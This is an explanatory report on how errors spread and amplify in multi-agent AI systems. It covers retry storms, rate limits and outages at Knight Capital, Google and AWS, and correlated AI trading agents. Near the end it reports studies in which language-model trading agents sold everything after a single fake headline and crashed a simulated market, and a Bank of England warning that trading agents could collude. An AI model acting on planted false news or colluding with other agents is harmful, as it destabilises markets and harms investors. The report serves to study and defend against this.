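An error can travel the full length of a strictly one-way chain even though the growth test rules out any spread. If each of four links passes the error on with probability 0.92, it gets through all four in 0.92⁴, or 72%, of single passes. Yet ρ(A) is 0 however long the chain is, because no route can continue past the last agent.

The codeword experiment includes this case. Xie and colleagues call the layout "layered", and their appendix describes it as five agents in a row, each read only by the next. Its growth factor of 0.995 implies a slow decline, yet 92% of the agents ended up affected. This figure is not directly comparable with the 72%, because it is an average over all five agents and the experiment gave each link several chances to pass the error on. LangChain and MetaGPT also pass information only forwards, and they ended with 89% and 100% of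 their agents affected.

The test fails here because it assesses whether an error would keep growing if the process went on indefinitely. A five-agent chain can fail completely after the error has been passed on just four times. Xie and colleagues call their measure a heuristic, "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor", and it does not provide a useful warning for one-way chains.

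A better method for such chains is to add up the effects along every route the error can actually take. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, do this by running each task with and without an error and measuring how far each agent's input and output change. They store the measured effects of each agent on its readers in a table W. The combined effect along all routes is then

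I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

I stands for the agent where the error starts, W for routes of one link, W² for routes of two links, and L for the number of links in the longest route. If agents talk for several rounds, each turn counts as a separate step, so the sum still ends. For the five-agent chain, the simplest version is the loop gain series cut off where the chain ends, 1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴, or about 4.3 affected agents out of five.

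Yu and colleagues tested the method on six workflows with three of Alibaba's Qwen models. It predicted how systems would rank by how strongly they reacted to errors, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly. Giving extra reference material to the agent the method selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. However, the method predicts how much the final output will change, and an answer's wording can change a lot without making it wrong.

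Chains can also accumulate errors that nobody planted. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) gave teams of agents a 12-step task of updating a small record. In a chain, one agent handled each step. In a star, four agents proposed an update at each step and a judge combined them. In a mesh, the agents criticised one another's proposals and then voted. The chain looked the most stable by a spectral measure related to ρ(A), but its total error was about 1.7 times that of the other two.

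Parks and Alharthi explain that each agent in the chain adds a small error and passes the total on. Averaging four independent proposals halves the typical random error at each step. But the star, which had the smallest total error, was the most sensitive to a deliberate change in the input. Its final value moved by 444 on average, compared with 238 in the chain. A design that averages out many small mistakes may therefore handle a single large one badly. The experiment used one small model and one task, and the star and mesh had more agents working on each step, so the exact ratios may not apply to other systems.

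To find where a chain goes wrong, an operator can score the errors in each agent's output and compare that score with the previous agent's. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes such a measure, which is positive where an agent makes the error worse and negative where it reduces the error. The paper also gives a figure for the whole chain. The step-by-step scores are more useful for repairs, because a chain can score well overall even if one agent adds errors and another happens to remove them.

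### Do teams of agents make more errors?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of agents with single agents on complete tasks. They tested 260 of the 270 possible combinations of five designs, nine models and six sets of tasks, because one model was unavailable for two of the task sets. The tasks ranged from web research and financial analysis to software repair and planning in Minecraft. They kept the tools, prompts and computing budgets the same across designs.

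One of the five designs was a single agent. In the "independent" design, several agents worked alone and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the "centralised" design, an orchestrator assigned work and checked the results. In the "decentralised" design, agents debated. The "hybrid" design combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams averaged a 63% success rate, compared with 35% for a single agent, because agents could study filings, news and operations separately. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, every team did worse than a single agent, and independent teams succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 57% for a single agent. The average change across all tasks and team designs was close to zero. The most robust finding was that extra agents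 help less when a single agent already does well, and the benefit tends to disappear when the single agent's success rate is above about 45%.

People often quote two other numbers from this work, which are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues define these trace-level measures as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, and estimate them from the text of the agents' activity logs. Independent teams do not fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

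The task-level measure divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates suggest an even smaller difference between teams and single agents for some designs.

| Design | Trace-level amplification | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
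| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.9.

The 17.2 figure is also a poor estimate of how errors spread because agents in the independent design never read one another's work, so they cannot pass errors to each other. The researchers also applied a single trace-level value for each design to all six sets of tasks. Trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on success once their statistical model included measures such as efficiency. The evidence does suggest that checking helps. Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 23% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent teams made about 5% more.

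The models were GPT-5 and its two smaller versions, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5. AI companies have since released much stronger ones. Kim and colleagues report that their equation correctly predicts the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. For three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3, it predicted that the hybrid design would do best, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time. Anyone choosing a design for a current model should run a new comparison.

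### What these estimates miss

Most of these calculations assume that agents make mistakes independently. Suppose three reviewing agents each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error once in a thousand cases. If they run on the same model and misread the same things, all three could miss it once in ten cases. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show in a theoretical model that adding agents cannot dilute a fault from a model they all share.

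A missing arrow on the map can be just as serious. If the last agent in the five-agent chain saves its report to a database, and the first agent searches that database the next day, the chain becomes a ring and ρ(A) rises from 0 to 1. With β at 0.92 and δ at 0.005, the growth factor goes from 0.995 to about 1.9. In the AI Village, a map of chat messages alone would have missed the empty file that misled the agents. Nagaraj and Lee add that cutting technical links may not contain a fault if agents can also persuade one another through ordinary messages.

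The rates can also change when the system is under strain. An agent short of time or context may check less and accept more. Reid and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each agent that accepts a claim adds to the pressure on the others to accept it. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if agents defer to each other more under stress, their failures become linked even without a shared outside shock. The model's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet calibrated it to real deployments.

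Small changes in β and δ can make a chain amplify errors that used to fade. The hub with β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3 had a growth factor of 0.9. If pressure raises β to 0.2 and lowers δ to 0.2, the factor becomes 1.2, and an error doubles in about four rounds. Operators should measure both rates under heavy load and with a persuasive error, and treat the chain as an amplifier if the factor exceeds 1 in either case.

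## Limiting how fast and how much each system may act

Rewiring a chain that amplifies errors and adding checks to it both work best against errors that somebody expected. A cap on how much each system may do in a given time limits the damage from any fault, including one that nobody foresaw. The cap doesn't improve the system's decisions, and a badly chosen one can prolong a failure.

### What to cap

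Operators can cap four quantities, and each cap leaves a gap.

| Cap | Useful against | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | A program stuck in a loop | One very large action |
| Value per hour, such as money spent | A large total loss | Harm with no obvious price, such as a thousand wrong emails |
| Attempts per request | Retries that multiply | A surge of new requests |
| Tasks in progress at once | Overload of a slow service | Tasks that fail instantly and free their places |

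A common way to cap actions is a token bucket. The bucket holds at most b tokens, the system spends one token per action, and a timer adds r tokens a second until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, further actions wait or fail. In any period of t seconds, the system can spend at most the b tokens it had saved plus the r × t that arrive in the meantime:

most actions in t seconds = b + r × t

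With b = 100 and r = 2 a second, the limit is 102 actions in one second, 1,300 in ten minutes and 7,300 in an hour. The bucket size b therefore matters most at the start of a fault, and the refill rate r matters most if the fault continues. A simpler counter that allows 1,300 actions every ten minutes and resets on the clock can allow 2,600 within seconds, because a system could use its whole allowance just before a reset and again just after it.

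Tokens can also stand for money. If an agent that issues refunds has a bucket that holds $500 and refills at $50 an hour, it can pay out at most $1,700 in a day. It can't make a single refund above $500, so larger ones have to go to a person.

A cap on simultaneous tasks reduces the load on a service when that service slows down. If a system may run 20 tasks at once, it can complete 40 a second when each takes half a second, but only 4 a second when each takes five seconds. By contrast, the volume-linked rule in the flash crash sped up selling as buyers disappeared. The cap gives little protection when errors come back quickly. If each task fails in a hundredth of a second, a cap of 20 allows 2,000 attempts a second.

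### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The US broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It had several limits in place in 2012, but none could stop its own order router. These details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody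 checked the work.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server ran the old function. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's software had recorded the completions but did not pass them on to the router.

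The router kept trading while staff looked for the fault. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

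The account that collected these unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million. At that morning's average pace, the router would have reached it in less than a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring tool depended on people watching it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router within a minute if the limit had been able to block orders.

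US law already required such a limit. The SEC had adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and its text appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011). A broker's controls must reject an order before it reaches the market if the order:

- would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- exceeds set limits on price or size, either alone or together with other orders over a short period; or
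- appears to be a duplicate.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC (2013) listed a comparison between the orders leaving the router and those entering it among the controls Knight lacked. That check would have been the most direct protection, because buying more shares than customers ordered is always an error, so nobody has to estimate how large a sum is dangerous.

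The rule lets each firm set its own thresholds. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, SEC staff said in 2014 only that firms must use "reasonable business judgment". FINRA, which supervises US brokers, has still found unreasonable capital and credit thresholds, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. An auditor should therefore check both that a limit can block an action and how much damage the system could do before reaching it.

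Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. The firm had assessed its own compliance beforehand and concluded that it met the requirements. According to the SEC, the firm had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### How retries multiply

Knight's router repeated work because it did not register that the work was complete. Far more often, software repeats work because an attempt failed. Retrying is sensible after a brief fault, such as a lost message, but harmful when a service is failing because it is overloaded.

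Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. Suppose a website calls an order service, which calls a storage service, which calls a database, and each of the three callers tries up to three times. If the database is down, the storage service tries three times and reports a failure. The order service calls it twice more, which brings the total to nine attempts, and the website then repeats the process twice. One click therefore causes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database requests, compared with three if only the website retries.

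An AI agent can add an unplanned layer of retries. When the agent reads an error message and decides to try again, the software beneath it may already have retried several times.

Tests under ordinary conditions rarely reveal the problem. When one database attempt in ten fails at random, the storage service nearly always succeeds within three tries, and the database receives only about 11% more requests than it would without retries. Requests multiply by 27 when every attempt fails, which is when the database is least able to handle them.

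Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer after each failure before retrying, for example one second, then two, four and eight. This gives the service time to recover from a short fault, but in a long outage it mostly postpones the retries. If 700 new requests arrive every second and each leads to three attempts, the service eventually receives 2,100 attempts a second, however long the gaps between them.

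Backoff also leaves clients retrying at the same time. If 10,000 clients lose their connections at the same moment and each waits exactly one second, they all reconnect at once. Adding a random delay of up to ten seconds would spread the reconnections to about 1,000 a second.

For long outages, a retry budget is more useful because it limits the total number of requests. The budget might allow a client one retry for every ten first attempts, so 700 requests a second could become at most 770. With a budget like this at each of three layers, the worst case is 1.1³, or about 1.33 times the original traffic, instead of 27 times.

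A retry budget can't help with a surge of new requests. The service then has to shed load, which means refusing some work immediately so that it can finish the rest. Refusing a request must take much less work than serving it. The service also needs to prioritize, for example by dropping background jobs before requests that a person is waiting for. Clients may retry whatever the service refuses, so load shedding works best when they have retry budgets too.

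### Why a system can stay down after the cause has gone

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes a pattern in which a system stays down after the trigger has gone because its own reactions keep it overloaded. In slides about a later study, Huang (2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Another program on the same machines cuts its capacity to 600. Requests begin to time out, clients retry them, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the other program stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 because requests are still timing out.

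Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derive the load below which such a system always recovers once the trigger has gone:

safe load = normal capacity ÷ (largest growth in load × largest loss of capacity)

Both factors in brackets result from the system's own reactions. In the example, retries double the load and capacity does not fall further, so the safe load is 1,000 ÷ 2, or 500 requests a second. An operator would have to cut new requests from 700 to below 500 and hold them there until the retries died away. Charapko (2024) illustrates the same point with a normal load of 750 and a safe level of 500. If overload also halved the service's capacity, for instance because a long queue filled its memory, the safe load would be 250.

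By the formula, a tighter limit on retries raises the safe load. With no limit, no load is safe. If each client may retry twice, retries can triple the load, so the safe load is 333. With the 10% budget described above, the safe load would be about 909, and the service could run at 700 without this danger if retries were the only reaction making things worse.

Keeping the load low enough to guarantee recovery is expensive, so few operators do it. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. The requests then time out, so nothing refills the cache.

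To find out how common such failures are, Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, added a case from inside Twitter, and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures, and engineers reduced the load directly in more than half. Some outages lasted for days. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade fitted the pattern. The study shows that retries are a common reason why large outages last, but it can't show how often retries do harm overall, because companies mostly publish reports on serious incidents and several of the cases were only plausible matches.

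Huang and colleagues also found that operators often didn't know how far to reduce the load, which slowed repairs. One database cluster that normally ran at 10–30% of capacity recovered by itself once the trigger had gone, as the formula would suggest. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues propose that engineers use queueing models and simulations to find the dangerous conditions in advance.

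Brooker (2021) praised the work by Bronson and colleagues but thought they overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems.

### Two outages in 2025

On 12 June 2025, a fault in Google Cloud disrupted services around the world. The fault was in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request has permission and is within its quota. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

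Google added new code to Service Control on 29 May and introduced it one region at a time. The gradual rollout did not expose the fault in the code, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. On 12 June somebody entered a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them. Google had limited how fast new code could spread but had set no similar limit for the data the code read.

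Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Smaller regions began to recover, but in some larger ones many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all depended on. The copies did not use randomised backoff, which is a random, increasing delay between attempts. Engineers had to slow the restarts by hand and send some traffic to other databases, and the worst-affected region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google promised to spread such data gradually in future and to check that its systems use randomised backoff.

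The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025 lasted much longer. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Two copies of this software were running at once. One fell behind and installed an old list of addresses over a newer one. The other then deleted the old list during a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no addresses in AWS's Northern Virginia region. The slow copy had checked that its list was newer than the previous one, but only before it started, and the check was out of date by the time it acted.

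This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the longer part of the outage followed. An AWS management system tracks the physical servers on which customers rent computing power. It holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it must keep renewing. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so many leases expired while it was down. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue, which AWS called "congestive collapse".

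AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. At 4:14 a.m., nearly two hours after the original fault had ended, engineers manually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. the system had renewed every lease. A limit on how many renewals ran at once might have prevented the collapse, because a smaller batch could have finished before timing out.

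The delay had meanwhile created a second backlog, in the software that sent network settings to new servers. Load balancers, which share traffic among servers, began using new servers before the settings had arrived. Some of these servers alternated between failing and passing health checks. Automatic safeguards then took capacity out of service, including equipment that was working properly. Engineers switched off this automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and customers' connection errors fell.

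AWS has since said it will cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove during such a failover. It also plans to limit the work entering its network-settings system based on queue length, and to test how the lease system recovers. The recovery test matters because ordinary load tests may never reproduce a situation in which thousands of leases have expired together.

Better retry limits might have shortened both outages, though they would not have prevented the blank policy or the deleted addresses. In each case, people removed the original fault well before service returned to normal, then had to limit the software's recovery attempts by hand because they were happening too fast.

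### What limits cost

A limit that slows a mistaken reaction also slows a correct one. If a load balancer may remove at most 10% of its servers a minute and a fire destroys half of them, it would keep sending some customers to dead machines for about five minutes. Exempting all protective actions from the limit would be risky, because removing apparently faulty servers was a protective action in the AWS outage, and it made matters worse. A safer exemption covers only actions that are harmless even when the system is wrong, such as pausing a payment for a few minutes.

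Limits also create queues. If requests arrive at 3 a second for an hour and a system may handle only 2 a second, the backlog reaches 3,600 requests, and the last one will wait half an hour. If arrivals then fall to 1 a second, the system needs another hour to catch up, and by then many of the waiting requests may be pointless. The queue therefore needs a limit on its length or on the age of its requests, and somebody has to decide what the system will discard.

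During the AWS recovery, the limits blocked many of the attempts customers made to start new servers. These failed with the message "request limit exceeded", even after the lease system was working again. Engineers began to relax the restrictions at 11:23 a.m., and new servers could start normally by 1:50 p.m. AWS also held back some background tasks in Lambda, its service for running short programs, so that requests needing an immediate answer could go first.

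Separate limits can also add up to more than a shared resource can handle. If 50 agents may each send 20 queries a second to a database that can answer 600, together they can send 1,000 a second without any of them breaking its limit. If each has a token bucket that holds 100, they can send 5,000 at once. The operator could divide the capacity equally and give each agent 12 queries a second, but when only five agents were busy, they could use only a tenth of the database's capacity.

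A power failure at a Google data centre in the UK in October 2026 shows the same problem on a larger scale. An underground cable failed and the backup generators did not start, which shut down one of the region's three zones (Google Cloud, 2026). Automatic systems moved work to the other two. Each move was reasonable for the individual customer, but together the moves used up the available computing capacity in those zones, and customers across the region saw delays and errors.

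Google's cap on simultaneous work in its data-analysis service, BigQuery, was too broad, so about 1% of certain requests failed for some customers who were not assigned to the damaged zone. A single cap protects the shared service, but an emergency in one group of customers can use up another group's allowance. Google is now improving the separation between groups. Once the zone's storage had recovered enough, engineers let traffic back in gradually so that the waiting jobs could clear.

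A shared counter can solve the problem of separate limits by tracking all 50 agents' use of the database together, so that a busy agent can use capacity that idle ones aren't using. However, every agent then depends on the counter. Google's outage in June 2025 began in this kind of system, Service Control, which checks quotas. When it crashed, it blocked valid requests. Google has promised to make it "fail open", so that requests can continue if a check breaks.

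That is a sensible choice for most database queries, where a few minutes without a quota do limited harm, but a poor one for a trading router or an agent that makes payments. If the limiter on such a system breaks, the system should stop, because a short period without limits could do more harm than a long outage.

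## Keeping many systems from reacting at the same moment

Separate limits give the least protection when one signal causes every system to use its full allowance at once. A random delay is enough to spread out retries, because it rarely matters which client reconnects first. Systems deciding whether to sell shares in a falling market are harder to spread out, since each may have a good reason to act immediately.

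### How similar decisions add up

Suppose 10,000 programs each buy or sell one share a day. If they decide independently, most purchases and sales cancel out, and the typical gap between the two is the square root of 10,000, or 100 shares. If the decisions of N programs have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the typical gap is

√[N + N(N − 1)ρ]

At a correlation of 0.1, the gap is about 3,160 shares. Limiting the size of each program's trades would not prevent this gap, because each program still trades only one share.

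A related formula gives the number of independent programs whose decisions would average out equally well:

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

At a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 programs are worth about ten independent ones, and so are a million. At 0.5 they are worth two.

AI models from different companies can behave similarly. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a finding that two leading models' measures of market sentiment had a correlation of 0.78. Ross and colleagues (2026) had language models trade a single asset in a simulated market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced the asset together, and that more capable models acted more alike. Kohli cites an estimate from the same work that about half of the variation in one model's behaviour is common to all models, so switching providers would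 not remove that half.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a rule that limited a fund's losses by selling shares as prices fell. In one version, the fund set a minimum for its total value and held shares worth a fixed multiple of the amount above that minimum.

For example, a fund worth $100 million with a minimum of $80 million and a multiple of three holds $60 million of shares. If share prices fall by 10%, its shares are worth $54 million and the fund is worth $94 million. That is $14 million above the minimum, so the fund may hold only $42 million of shares. It therefore sells $12 million of them, or $2 for every $1 it lost.

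Portfolio insurance works for one fund as long as other investors are willing to buy. By October 1987, according to Kohli, portfolio insurance formulas governed $60–90 billion of shares, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling. On 19 October, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. Economists still disagree about how much of that fall portfolio insurance caused.

The size of the effect depends on how much money follows the rule. Suppose that funds using the formula above hold $75 billion of shares, and that selling $1 billion of shares lowers prices by 0.3%. A 1% fall costs the funds $0.75 billion, so they sell $1.5 billion, which lowers prices by another 0.45%. The loop gain is 0.45, and the original fall grows to about 1.8 times its size. If twice as much money follows the rule, the gain is 0.9 and the fall grows to ten times its size, even though no fund has changed its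 own rule.

Investors can also sell at the same time without using the same formula. In August 2007, funds that used computer models to trade and held similar shares all reduced their holdings at once.

### A simulation of AI wealth managers

Kohli, an independent researcher, built a simulation in October 2026 to test which kinds of similarity worsen a market fall. Its agents each manage a client's portfolio of cash and 20 large US shares, and in the main runs they hold 5% of the market. The simulation takes its underlying price changes from 8,312 days of real trading between 1990 and 2022 and reshuffles them in blocks of about 20 days to keep turbulent periods together.

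An agent's opinion of each share has a part common to all AI models, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to the client. The agent acts on new opinions only when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large price moves. Agents also tend to expect recent price trends to continue.

Automatic risk rules run every day, whether or not the client is there. Half the agents use a volatility target, which cuts their shareholdings when prices become more erratic. Three in ten use a drawdown rule, which halves the shareholding once the portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. The agents trade immediately, and their trades move prices by a square-root law, so selling four times as much moves the price twice as far. The effect on prices fades as other investors absorb the trades.

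Kohli measures how far the agents' own trading moves the share index over each five-day period. The tail loss, the fall exceeded in only the worst 1% of periods, was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5% and 2.16% when they held 15%.

Kohli compared these agents with an older kind of automated adviser that used the same opinions but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The faster agents produced 1.47 to 1.90 times the tail loss of the slower advisers, depending on the agents' share of the market. These ratios are rough. At a 5% share, the estimate was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

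Ordinary statistics barely showed the danger. The index's annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when agents held 15% of the market, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would have missed the danger.

### What reduced the selling

Kohli then tested several remedies in paired runs. Both runs in a pair had the same price history, clients and opinions, so any difference came from the remedy. The table gives the average change in the tail loss and the margin of a 95% confidence interval, in percentage points.

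| Remedy | Change in tail loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | 0% | ±5 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% | ±4 |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% | ±6 |
| Spreading trades over ten days | −36% | ±10 |
| A cap on the agents' total trading | −35% | ±4 |
| Varying the risk rules' parameters | −52% | ±6 |
| Five-day trading, varied parameters and the cap together | −63% | ±4 |

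The cap takes effect when the agents' combined trading reaches 20% of a day's normal volume, and then limits it to 10%. On its own, it applied on 14.6% of days. A tighter version cut the tail loss by 59%, nearly as much as all three remedies together, but it restricted trading on more than half of all days. When combined with the other two remedies, the cap applied on only 0.7% of days, because they had already spread out most of the selling.

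The three remedies overlap, so together they cut the tail loss by less than the 76% or so expected if each had kept its full effect. Varying the parameters produced most of the reduction, and the other two removed roughly a quarter of the loss that remained.

The best remedy also depends on which risk rule the agents use. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the parameters cut the tail loss by 65% and spreading trades over five days cut it by 19%. When every agent used a drawdown rule, spreading trades cut it by 34%, while varying the parameters cut it by 8%, which could have been due to chance.

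Kohli's standard volatility target is proportional to how much of a client's money is normally in shares, so cautious and bold clients both start selling when the market's annual volatility passes roughly 20%. Slower trading doesn't change that shared threshold, but clients respond at different times if their targets are not all set in the same proportion.

Drawdown rules already trigger at different points for clients with different proportions of shares. A client with 90% of their money in shares loses 15% when the market falls by about 17%, while a client with 30% in shares loses that much only when the market halves. The danger is that each client then sells abruptly. If the sales are spread over several days, prices fall less and fewer other clients reach their limits.

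Operators outside finance can use the same remedies. Suppose a manufacturer has 200 purchasing agents that each switch suppliers when more than 5% of deliveries arrive late. If late deliveries rise to 6%, all 200 move their orders and overwhelm the second supplier. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 4% and 8%, only about half would switch. But all of them would still switch at once if late deliveries jumped to 15%, so the operator also needs to limit how many agents can switch in one day.

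Such changes could weaken the protection the rules give each client. Kohli found no measurable harm to clients from the full combination, and spreading trades over five days left them better off by about 0.4 percentage points a year, partly because slower trades cost less. But the measure combines each client's average return with its variability and averages the result across clients, so it could hide harm to a few clients whose shares were sold too late in a sudden crash.

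### When more AI providers help

One chatbot provider had 80.5% of worldwide use in September 2026. Kohli calculates that, at this concentration, the opinions of any number of agents vary only as much as those of about two independent investors. Perfect diversity among providers would raise this number only to about 3.5, because the models still have much in common.

Even that improvement did not reduce the tail loss. An agent usually sells one share to buy another, so opinions that agents have in common push some prices up and others down without moving the index much. When Kohli made agents act more strongly on their opinions, disruption to the relative prices of shares rose from 3.27% to 4.45%, while the tail loss for the index hardly changed. The whole market falls when agents cut their total shareholdings, and in this simulation they did so mainly because of the risk rules. Those rules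 respond to the same prices whichever company supplies the model.

Using different providers does help when only one of them is wrong. Kohli gave one provider's agents falsely pessimistic views for five days, as might happen if someone tampered with its news source. The index fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, by 0.67% when it served 40%, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same false news reached every provider, the index fell by between 1.2% and 1.3%, regardless of the number of providers. The combined remedy for trading and risk rules reduced a fall from 1.22% to 0.64%.

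An auditor should treat a shared model and a shared trigger as separate risks. Kohli used 240 simulated economies to test which measurements gave the best warning. An index based on the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses, while the concentration of providers explained none. No single firm can calculate the combined trades, but Kohli shows that firms could pool encrypted totals without revealing individual clients' trades.

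### How far to trust the simulation

The main result held when Kohli repeated the test of the combined remedy in the model under 14 alternative assumptions, including different price effects and numbers of agents. The remedy cut the tail loss by between 59% and 70% each time.

Those tests cannot show whether the model resembles the real world. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Nobody has data on how such agents trade at scale, so their share of the market is an assumption. The 20 shares are all large and American, and the model treats them as equal in size. It contains no bonds or thinly traded shares, where forced selling would move prices further. It also leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' sales and either soften a fall by buying or deepen it by selling first.

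The square-root law is another important assumption because it makes each additional sale move the price less. When Kohli instead made price effects proportional to the amount sold and gave every agent a risk rule, raising the agents' market share from 5% to 20% increased the tail loss from 3.08% to 10.52%.

Automatic selling is most dangerous when prices fall fast, judging by Kohli's replays of real market falls with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.58 percentage points. With the combined remedy, they deepened it by 2.52 points, though the margin around that figure is larger than the figure itself. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents reduced the maximum fall by 1.48 points, because they sold early and began buying back before prices reached the bottom.

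### When a language model decides to sell

Kohli's AI models mostly move money between shares, while fixed rules decide when to cut risk. If a language model also decides when to cut risk, a misleading news story can directly trigger a market-wide sell-off.

Wang and Saxena asked three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, how they would trade one shareholding. All three sold everything after a single fake headline. They did the same when shown real hoaxes, including a fake press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Using three providers would have given no protection here.

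Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that made decisions the same way into a simulated market. With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold its whole holding in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. In a separate test without false news, they started a crash about as large as the one in 2010 and added 400 agents that sell when prices fall, which deepened the crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

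Automatic halts and strict loss limits removed both effects when they worked outside the language model. The standard pause that US exchanges apply to large shares did not start in any of the 300 runs with the headline. A designer who adopts loss limits should check what they do when triggered. A limit that blocks further orders adds no selling, but one that forces a sale could recreate portfolio insurance if many agents share the same threshold.

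The same paper audits 15 published designs for AI trading systems. None describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven of the designs come with code, and none of that code enforces a position limit or an automatic loss limit outside the model. None of it places real orders, however, so a firm would have to add software before trading with it and could add limits at the same time. The audit shows which safeguards people may be missing if they copy these designs, but it provides little evidence about the systems trading firms use.

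### How close markets are to this

The Bank of England has worried about herding, in which many traders buy or sell the same things together, since before AI agents were common. In May 2024, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported a speech by Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, who expected AI traders to behave more alike and amplify shocks. In October 2025, Hall told Members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In a speech on 11 November 2026, *Principals and Agents*, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

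The Bank's evidence suggests that the most dangerous uses are still uncommon. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, citing a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). She added that this could change quickly.

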